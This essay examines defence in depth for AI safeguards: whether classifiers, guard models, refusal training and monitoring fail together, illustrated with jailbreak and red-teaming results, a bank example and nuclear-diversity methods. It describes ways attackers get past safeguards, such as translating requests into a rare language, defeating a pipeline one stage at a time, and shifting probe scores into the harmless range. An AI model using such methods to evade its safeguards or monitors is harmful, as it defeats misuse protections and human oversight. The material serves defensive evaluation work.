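Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all said in published safety documents that they intend to use defence in depth, according to the science journalism site Foom. Leonard Dung told Foom in an interview about his paper with Mai that there had been little systematic thinking about what this approach requires. Dung and Mai complain that companies invoke a principle that calls for independent protections but use techniques that tend to fail together.

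A developer can intend to use several layers without claiming that they are independent, though. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows how careful such statements can be. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later, after the US government imposed export controls. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

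When Anthropic restored access, it described several safety mechanisms, "each of which alone does not provide perfect defense", and said that together they make the model "very difficult to misuse". They include training the model to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and later analysis of misuse patterns. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't claim that these mechanisms fail independently, and it gave no failure rate for all of them combined.

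It does give one impressive figure: in over 99% of cases, a new classifier blocks the technique that the Amazon researchers found. That figure covers one classifier against one known technique, which Anthropic had trained it to stop. It doesn't measure the stack's success rate against attackers in general. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

An earlier plan from Anthropic comes closer to claiming that each safeguard adds coverage. It proposed four layers of safeguards, "each designed to catch potential misuse that might pass through previous barriers". That is the right aim, but measuring each layer's miss rate separately wouldn't show that later layers catch what earlier ones miss.

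A report can easily make a test of one part sound like a test of the whole, even when safety specialists write it. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April. Three days later, the company clarified that its red teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

The most detailed attack results are also for a single layer. Anthropic compared automated red teaming with bug bounties on three generations of its biological classifiers. The automated system and the bounty participants tried to get answers to the same eight questions for each generation. Across the 24 combinations of generation and question, the automated system matched the best human submission in one and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

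This result shows that the automated system is very good at finding ways past these classifiers. But it compares only the best attack from each source. The bounty hunters might have found attacks that the automated system missed, so it doesn't show that the bounty is redundant. It also doesn't show how many of the attacks would have got past Anthropic's other safeguards.

Some published evidence does concern the whole system. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. A jailbreak that works on the released model has to get past every safeguard that acts before the answer arrives, so searching for one tests those safeguards together. However,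 these findings are qualitative, and the strength of the evidence from a search that finds nothing depends on how much effort went into it.

Anthropic is also working with other companies on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The current proposal would score how much capability a jailbreak provides, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. It would not score how many safeguards the jailbreak defeated, so a jailbreak that works for one narrow task might score low even if it got past every safeguard.

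### What rules and checklists reward

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that developers' own safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act. A measure can therefore begin in a company's policy, pass into a law and then appear in a catalogue that draws on both. A reader who sees it in all three places may mistake this for agreement among three independent experts. Anthropic reports considerable overlap in the core requirements of the voluntary frameworks it follows, so signing several of them adds less than one would expect from the number signed.

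Laws also serve purposes that hardly depend on the number of barriers. Bregkou describes the EU AI Act as focusing on duties such as transparency, risk assessment and human oversight, while leaving the security of computer infrastructure to others. A regulator may reasonably require both a risk assessment and human oversight without assuming that either would stop an attack the other missed. A company risks overcounting when it presents its compliance with each duty as another layer of protection.

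Certification has a similar limit, because confirming that two controls exist doesn't show that one works when the other fails. A company can check itself against the AI Controls Matrix by answering 320 questions, and can submit the answers for the first level of the alliance's certification. The second level requires an outside audit. An auditor can confirm that each control exists, which is valuable because a listed classifier may not be running on all the traffic.

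A score based on such a list could count the same work more than once. The MIT page gives five examples under testing and auditing: third-party audits, red teaming, penetration testing, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and bug bounties. Suppose two companies each hire a firm to do the same investigation, which covers the first four. One company reports it as "external testing", and the other reports four measures. A rating that gives one point per measure would give the second company four times as many points.

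A company with a fixed budget might also buy a second guard model to fill an empty row on a form, even if improving the first would stop more attacks. Both incentives are inferences from how counting works, and none of these catalogues contains evidence that a company has split its measures or bought a near-copy to raise a score. Such behaviour would also be hard to detect from outside, because a company may have other good reasons for describing its tests separately.

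### Does overcounting misdirect research?

Funders who believe that every new name is a new protection may pay for many variants of one idea. The extra cloud rules that Yang tested are a small example of this potential waste, because a funder who saw only the rule layer's improved score would have thought the work worthwhile.

OscarD suggests that aligning systems far more capable than people seems so hard that researchers may avoid it and build many smaller, less important defences instead. In a comment on the essay, Chris Leong says that weak layers don't amount to defence in depth, comparing them to six children standing in front of a tank.

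The claim that overcounting diverts research money to near-copies is plausible, but it remains an inference with little direct evidence behind it. Only 9 of the 831 entries are for model alignment, but this doesn't show how much funding it receives, because the documents mostly give advice to organisations and don't report spending. Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of entries doesn't necessarily reflect how important a mitigation is or how many companies use it. A single entry could also stand for a very large research programme.

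### In defence of long lists

Developers can fairly reply that they seldom multiply the failure rates of their safeguards. Anthropic mostly describes its safeguards publicly in words rather than numbers, and it often organises its assessments by threat. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. It notes that Anthropic names the mitigating factors for each route to harm and estimates the strength of each factor. This avoids treating protections on different routes as successive barriers.

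Leaving out numbers doesn't remove the problem. A reader who sees seven mitigations may still feel safer than one who sees three, and a verbal claim such as "very difficult to misuse" is harder to refute than a failure rate.

Overlapping safeguards can still help. OscarD points out that even a layer that is unlikely to stop attackers may delay them, reveal that an attack is under way or use up their resources. A count of attacks that got through would miss some of these benefits. For example, an alarm that alerts staff within a minute blocks no requests itself, but it may allow them to suspend the account before the attacker can finish a plan that needs fifty requests.

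Organisations sometimes duplicate a measure on purpose. A company might let employees report a danger to their manager, to a safety team or anonymously to an outside firm. The three channels would often carry the same report, but if the manager caused the danger, an employee may use only the outside channel. Someone who merged the three into one entry called "reporting" might then cut two of them to save money.

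OscarD's preference for one very secure layer extends to safety arguments. To show that a superintelligent system is aligned, OscarD would far rather have one strong argument whose steps people can check than several vaguer ones. More layers also make a system more complex, which makes mistakes in the safety argument more likely and gives attackers more interactions to exploit.

The commenter zeshen objects that safety engineers don't usually see a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. They add a second barrier because even a very good one can fail, and they don't take that as a reason to accept weaker barriers. OscarD replies that developers do have to choose because resources are limited.

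Whether several weak safeguards are better than one strong one depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose a developer can use either one safeguard that misses 1% of harmful cases or three that each miss 10%. If the three fail independently, together they miss only 0.1%, a tenth as many as the single safeguard. But if a shared weakness makes all three miss the same 2% of cases, and their other failures are independent, together they miss slightly more than 2%, about twice as many as the single safeguard. The three are better only if the shared weakness affects less than about 0.9% of cases.

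The same reasoning applies to safety arguments, though the strong option is harder to find. OscarD concedes that an argument for a very low risk may contain an unnoticed mistake. If there is a 1% chance of such a mistake, an argument that puts the risk at one in a million can't by itself justify that much confidence. A second argument would help if it doesn't depend on the same mistake.

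## How should one decide whether to count two mitigations as one or two?

Someone who claims that two safeguards protect better than one needs evidence that the second stops harm that gets past the first. Added coverage should be the deciding criterion for such claims, because it measures how much less harm gets through when the second safeguard is added. The other criteria help explain added coverage, or predict it where nobody has tested it.

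### A procedure

| Step | What it can settle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the threat, the target system and the attacker | which question the other steps answer | a short document |
| Write down how each safeguard works and what it depends on | whether one is a copy of the other, and which shared parts could disable both | access to design documents |
| List the conditions that could defeat both | where to aim the tests | expert time |
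| Run both on the same harmful cases | how many known cases get past both | a labelled set with enough cases that beat the existing stack |
| Repeat the runs, and compare cases of similar difficulty | whether a result is more than chance, and partly why the safeguards fail together | extra runs, and verdicts from other safeguards |
| Try the attacks that beat one safeguard on the other | that they share a weakness, if the attacks also work there; very little, if they don't | little, once the attacks exist |
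| Attack the whole stack, with and without the new safeguard | how much it adds against an attacker who adapts | skilled attackers or a long automated search |
| Report added coverage and added false refusals | whether the safeguard is worth having | a set of harmless requests that resembles real traffic |

An auditor doesn't need to test two safeguards if the design documents show that they are copies running at the same point. Dung and Mai's table of failure modes for alignment techniques is a good template for the list of shared conditions.

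Measuring added coverage takes fewer verdicts than measuring a correlation, because the new safeguard only has to judge the cases that the existing stack missed. But there must be enough missed cases, and a stack that misses 1% leaves only ten in a set of 1,000. In one of the three sets in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, none of the 129 dangerous actions got past both the rules and a judge, but that result is compatible with a joint miss rate as high as 2.8%.

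The cases also need reliable labels. An independent annotator checked 224 cloud cases for Yang and disagreed with the labels on 31. Yang dropped those 31 cases, which is reasonable but may have removed some of the hardest ones for safeguards.

Repeating the runs matters because many safeguards are partly random. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared pairs of safeguards with repeated attacks on an unprotected model. A simpler control for a fixed set of cases is to run the old safeguard again on the cases it missed. If it catches some of them the second time, a new safeguard has to catch more than the rerun did to be worth adding.

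The attack on the whole stack needs a control too. If the attack fails, the testers should check that it can beat each safeguard alone, since a weak attack makes any stack look strong. They should also let the attacker try to break the stack one stage at a time. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that McKenzie and colleagues (2026) defeated a pipeline of safeguards this way.

### An example with three safeguards

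Suppose a bank has a guard model, A, and can add only one more safeguard. B is another guard model, trained on much the same English data as A but also on data in many other languages. C is a set of fixed rules that search for dangerous English phrases. The bank's testers make 1,000 harmful attempts in English.

| Safeguard | Misses alone | Attempts that get past it and A | Further attempts it stops when added to A |
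|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | – | – |
| B | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| C | 300 | 30 | 70 |

Used alone, C is far worse than B, but it is the better addition to A. When B is added, 70 attempts still get past both safeguards, compared with 30 when C is added. If failures were independent, 8 attempts would get past A and B, and 30 would get past A and C. C therefore does as well as an independent safeguard with its miss rate. B does much worse than that because it mostly fails on the same attempts as A. Their failures have a correlation (φ) of 0.76, close to the maximum of 0.88 possible with their miss rates. In total, A and B are equivalent to 1.1 independent safeguards, and A and C are equivalent to 2.

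The bank can fairly count A and C as two protections against this attack. B is harder to classify. It stops 30 attempts that A misses, but if a second run of A would catch 25 of those, B is hardly better than running A twice.

B might also replace A, since it misses fewer attempts. The table doesn't show whether B and C would make a better pair than A and C. Anywhere from 0 to 40 attempts could get past both B and C, so the bank would have to count how many do.

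C is clearly a distinct protection, but it may still not be worth adding. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmless requests, B refuses 5 that A accepts and C refuses 60 that A accepts, and that one real request in 10,000 is harmful. In a million requests, A would miss about 10 harmful ones. Adding B would stop 3 of those and refuse about 5,000 more harmless requests, while adding C would stop 7 and refuse about 60,000 more. The bank might prefer B, or use C only for large transfers.

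The harmless requests in such a test have to resemble the bank's own. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their middle probe to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, but it caused refusals at a far higher rate on harmless requests that looked like harmful ones.

### The same safeguards against another attacker

Now suppose the attacker translates every request into a language that is rare online. The safeguards haven't changed, but the results have.

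| Safeguard | Misses alone | Attempts that get past it and A | Further attempts it stops when added to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | – | – |
| B | 150 | 120 | 280 |
| C | 900 | 380 | 20 |

B is now a much better addition than C, because it can read many of the translated requests, while C finds few of its English phrases in them. An attacker who can write in both kinds of language will use whichever works, so the bank may need both B and C.

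A claim that two safeguards are distinct should therefore state the conditions under which it holds. For example, a report might say, "In our March test with English requests, C stopped 70 of the 100 attempts that got past A. Adding C also raised refusals of harmless requests by 60 per 1,000." Other people can repeat that test and dispute the result, whereas "We have two independent layers" is too vague to check.

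### When the steps disagree

If two safeguards work differently but miss the same cases, an auditor should count them as one protection against the tested threat. The developer may still have good reason to keep both, because one may catch a different attack that the other misses, as happened with the likelihood filter and the early probe on a string of gibberish.

Two safeguards can also work alike but miss different cases. The auditor can credit the measured gain from using both, and should then aim an adaptive attack at whatever they share, such as the base model underlying two guard models.

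φ can be low even when the new safeguard stops almost nothing that the existing one misses, because unequal miss rates limit how high φ can go. The number of additional cases it stops is then the better guide. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* discusses related work on combining classifiers by Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), who likewise showed that measures of diversity track a combination's accuracy only imperfectly.

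A safeguard may also add coverage on a fixed set of cases but not against an attacker who adapts. The developer can then claim protection against accidents and casual misuse, but not against a determined attacker. If no single attack transfers from one safeguard to the other but an attack on the stack succeeds, the developer should go by the stack result, because real attackers will face the stack.

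### Will coverage on known cases predict new ones?

A serious objection to using added coverage is that it describes cases somebody has already collected, while future attackers will write new ones. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the middle probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the prompts from the attack on it, because the attack had moved their scores into the harmless range. The most accurate guard model in Young's study also did far worse on new prompts than on public ones.

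The objection applies more to old test sets than to measuring added coverage. Testers can write cases after the developers have finished the safeguard, hold back whole kinds of attack during development, and let attackers adapt. These methods still measure added coverage, but on cases closer to the ones that matter. Judging by mechanism has the same problem, since it also requires predicting results on untested cases, usually more roughly.

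Testing will always miss some attacks that nobody thought of, so a developer may reasonably keep a safeguard with a new mechanism as a reserve against them, even if it has added nothing so far, provided it takes few resources to run and refuses few harmless requests. The developer can accurately describe it as having a different mechanism but no measured added coverage.

When there are no test results, the best guide is whether the two mitigations work by different mechanisms. Yang suggests that the value of a new layer depends on whether its mechanism is new to the stack and how well it performs on the relevant cases. The four layers added in that study fit this pattern, but four is too few to establish it. Yang also predicts that a weak layer whose mechanism is already in the stack would add almost nothing, but had no such layer to test.

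### How nuclear regulators judge difference without test data

Reactor safety systems rarely fail, so engineers can't count their joint failures the way a bank can count missed prompts. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out how to judge from a system's design whether its parts are different. An analyst divides the system into blocks, such as single computers, whose internal failures can't spread to other equipment. The analyst must treat two blocks as identical unless the chance that one cause defeats both is acceptably low. If the blocks are identical, the analyst can't simply multiply their failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail.

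To argue that two blocks differ, the analyst compares them on six attributes and documents the basis for each claim. The right-hand column of the table is an analogy and isn't part of the nuclear method.

| Attribute | A strong difference in a reactor | A similar difference between AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Design | analogue and digital technology | a fixed rule and an LLM judge |
| Equipment | fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers | different base models |
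| Function | inserting control rods and adding boron | blocking a request and limiting what an agent can do |
| People | different companies | separate teams that write the training examples |
| Signal | pressure and neutron flux | the wording of a request and the files an agent opens |
| Software | different algorithms and program logic | different training data and methods |

Preckshot warns about differences that are mostly superficial. Two suppliers may buy the same circuit boards from one manufacturer and sell them under their own names. Engineers also used to claim diversity when one circuit triggered a shutdown by switching on and another by switching off, a difference that a single "not" instruction produces in software.

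Two fundamentally different equipment designs from one manufacturer rank as more diverse than the same design from two manufacturers. This agrees with the finding that using another vendor's language model usually lowers the failure correlation only a little. A company with little experience of nuclear plants would add diversity, but might make basic errors that a more experienced company would avoid.

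The analyst then supposes that all the identical blocks fail at once, with the most harmful credible output, and checks whether the rest of the plant keeps radiation within legal limits. Any AI developer could copy this exercise with little effort. The bank could assume that every safeguard that depends on the main model fails on the same request, and ask what would still stop a fraudulent transfer. If the remaining safeguard is a human reviewer, the bank can use another nuclear rule, under which manual action is an acceptable backup only if operators have enough time and information. An employee who approves 300 payments an hour probably doesn't have enough of either.

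Preckshot's method doesn't specify how much difference is enough. According to the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), plant operators found the method hard to apply. They typically concluded that differences in people were the attribute they could claim with the least regulatory uncertainty, although Preckshot had called that attribute's importance the hardest to assess. Without clear acceptance criteria, companies may rely on whichever difference is easiest to claim.

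The 2010 study looked at practice in aviation, space flight, railways, chemical plants and foreign reactors, and derived three acceptable combinations, based on analogue and digital systems, on microprocessors and programmable logic chips, or on two different kinds of microprocessor. Designers who use two kinds of microprocessor must also deliberately use different program logic in each, whereas the logic of an analogue system already differs from that of a digital one. Plant operators can also propose another combination if they justify it.

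According to the study, nobody can prove that deliberately different designs will fail independently, or quantify how much the difference helps, so it relies on expert judgement and established practice. Regulators still face this problem. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides its reviewers on failures that hidden design defects could cause in several digital systems at once.

AI auditors should count two safeguards as one until somebody shows a relevant difference between them. They have less reason to rely on judgement alone, because many AI safeguards fail often enough to test. Attackers also look for weaknesses the safeguards share, which a checklist of design differences can easily miss.

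### What guidance on AI safeguards requires

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they face, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then justifies the conclusion. The evidence can come from attacks on all the safeguards together or on individual components. No step requires the developer to show that two safeguards stop different attacks.

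*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids the need to count mitigations by testing them together. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In the paper's example, paid testers try to get a model to fulfil a set of dangerous requests while refusal training and classifiers are both in place. The developer records whether the testers succeed and how much time they need.

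The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. Account bans, for example, would keep interrupting the testers, so in the main test the developer only tells them when a ban would have occurred and adds a penalty to their time. The penalty depends on how long a separate team takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account. A jailbreak that never looks suspicious incurs no penalty, so the method doesn't credit bans with slowing attackers who avoid them.

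Clymer and colleagues then work out how the delay changes an attacker's chance of causing harm:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards for those requests. The function p_pre gives the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and p_post gives it with them. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and makes 10 a day. Without safeguards, that takes 10 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and many will give up before then.

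An auditor could use this to measure added coverage in days. If removing one of two classifiers lowers E(100) from 40 days to 38, the same tricks probably beat both. If it lowers E(100) to 15, each classifier blocks tricks that the other misses. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It suits harms that take weeks of requests better than harms that take only a few requests.

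Developers can also argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) separates this from the argument that safeguards keep a capable model from causing harm. A jailbreak can defeat the safeguards, but it can't give the model knowledge it doesn't have. The argument from inability fails instead when tests have underestimated what the model can do.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends reporting false refusals and covering each major deployment separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Two safeguards that the auditor counted separately on one platform may not both be running on another.

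The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by function, such as limiting what a model knows. It makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards, because measuring how they resist new attacks is an active area of research. Two safeguards from different categories are good candidates for testing, but the difference in category isn't evidence that the safeguards fail on different cases.

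*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates that link every claim to an argument and evidence. In that format, the claim that two safeguards fail on different cases would need its own evidence, which a diagram with two boxes wouldn't supply. Lee, Zhu and colleagues also point out that an outside provider may update a model without notice. If a guard model or a judge depends on that provider, the evidence may go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises existing safety cases for alignment because they rarely consider how to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. A count of safeguards should therefore include a date and a list of changes that would require a new test.

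### Mitigations that nobody can test with prompts

Nobody can test a policy that protects whistleblowers by running 1,000 harmful attempts against it, but a developer can still say what such a measure is supposed to change, what it depends on, and what evidence there is that it works.

Clymer and colleagues' risk model helps with the first of these. It calculates risk from the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Safeguards on the AI model make attempts take longer to succeed. Measures that strengthen society, such as fixing weaknesses in power grids, reduce the damage or make success harder even without AI. A developer can list measures separately when they change different parts of the calculation, but should estimate each effect with the others already in place, because a stronger power grid might mainly stop clumsy attacks that the safeguards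 would have stopped anyway.

Staged release limits how many people can exploit a flaw before the developer finds it. Suppose a company gives a model to 1,000 vetted customers for a month before opening it to a million people. If someone discovers a serious jailbreak in that month, few people can use it. But if the company's monitoring misses the jailbreak, access will widen on schedule. Staged release and monitoring are different measures, yet in this case they fail together. The company can claim that staged release limits early exposure, but any further benefit depends on the monitoring.

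Whistleblower protection mostly helps people discover that something else has failed, for example that a classifier isn't running on some of the traffic. It resembles what the AI Security Institute calls maintenance safeguards, which keep other safeguards effective over time. Its value depends on someone acting on the report. If reports go to the same executive who ignored the safety team's warnings, the reporting channel and the safety team share a failure mode.

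A company can still gather some evidence about its reporting channel. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response to new threats before release. In one of their simulations, risk passes the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer who can reliably fix or restrict the model within one month has time to spare. A company could test its reporting channel similarly by submitting a realistic report and timing how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop a release. If the report arrives within two days, the company can claim that the channel takes two days, but it still doesn't have a probability of the channel failing that it could multiply by its classifier's miss rate.
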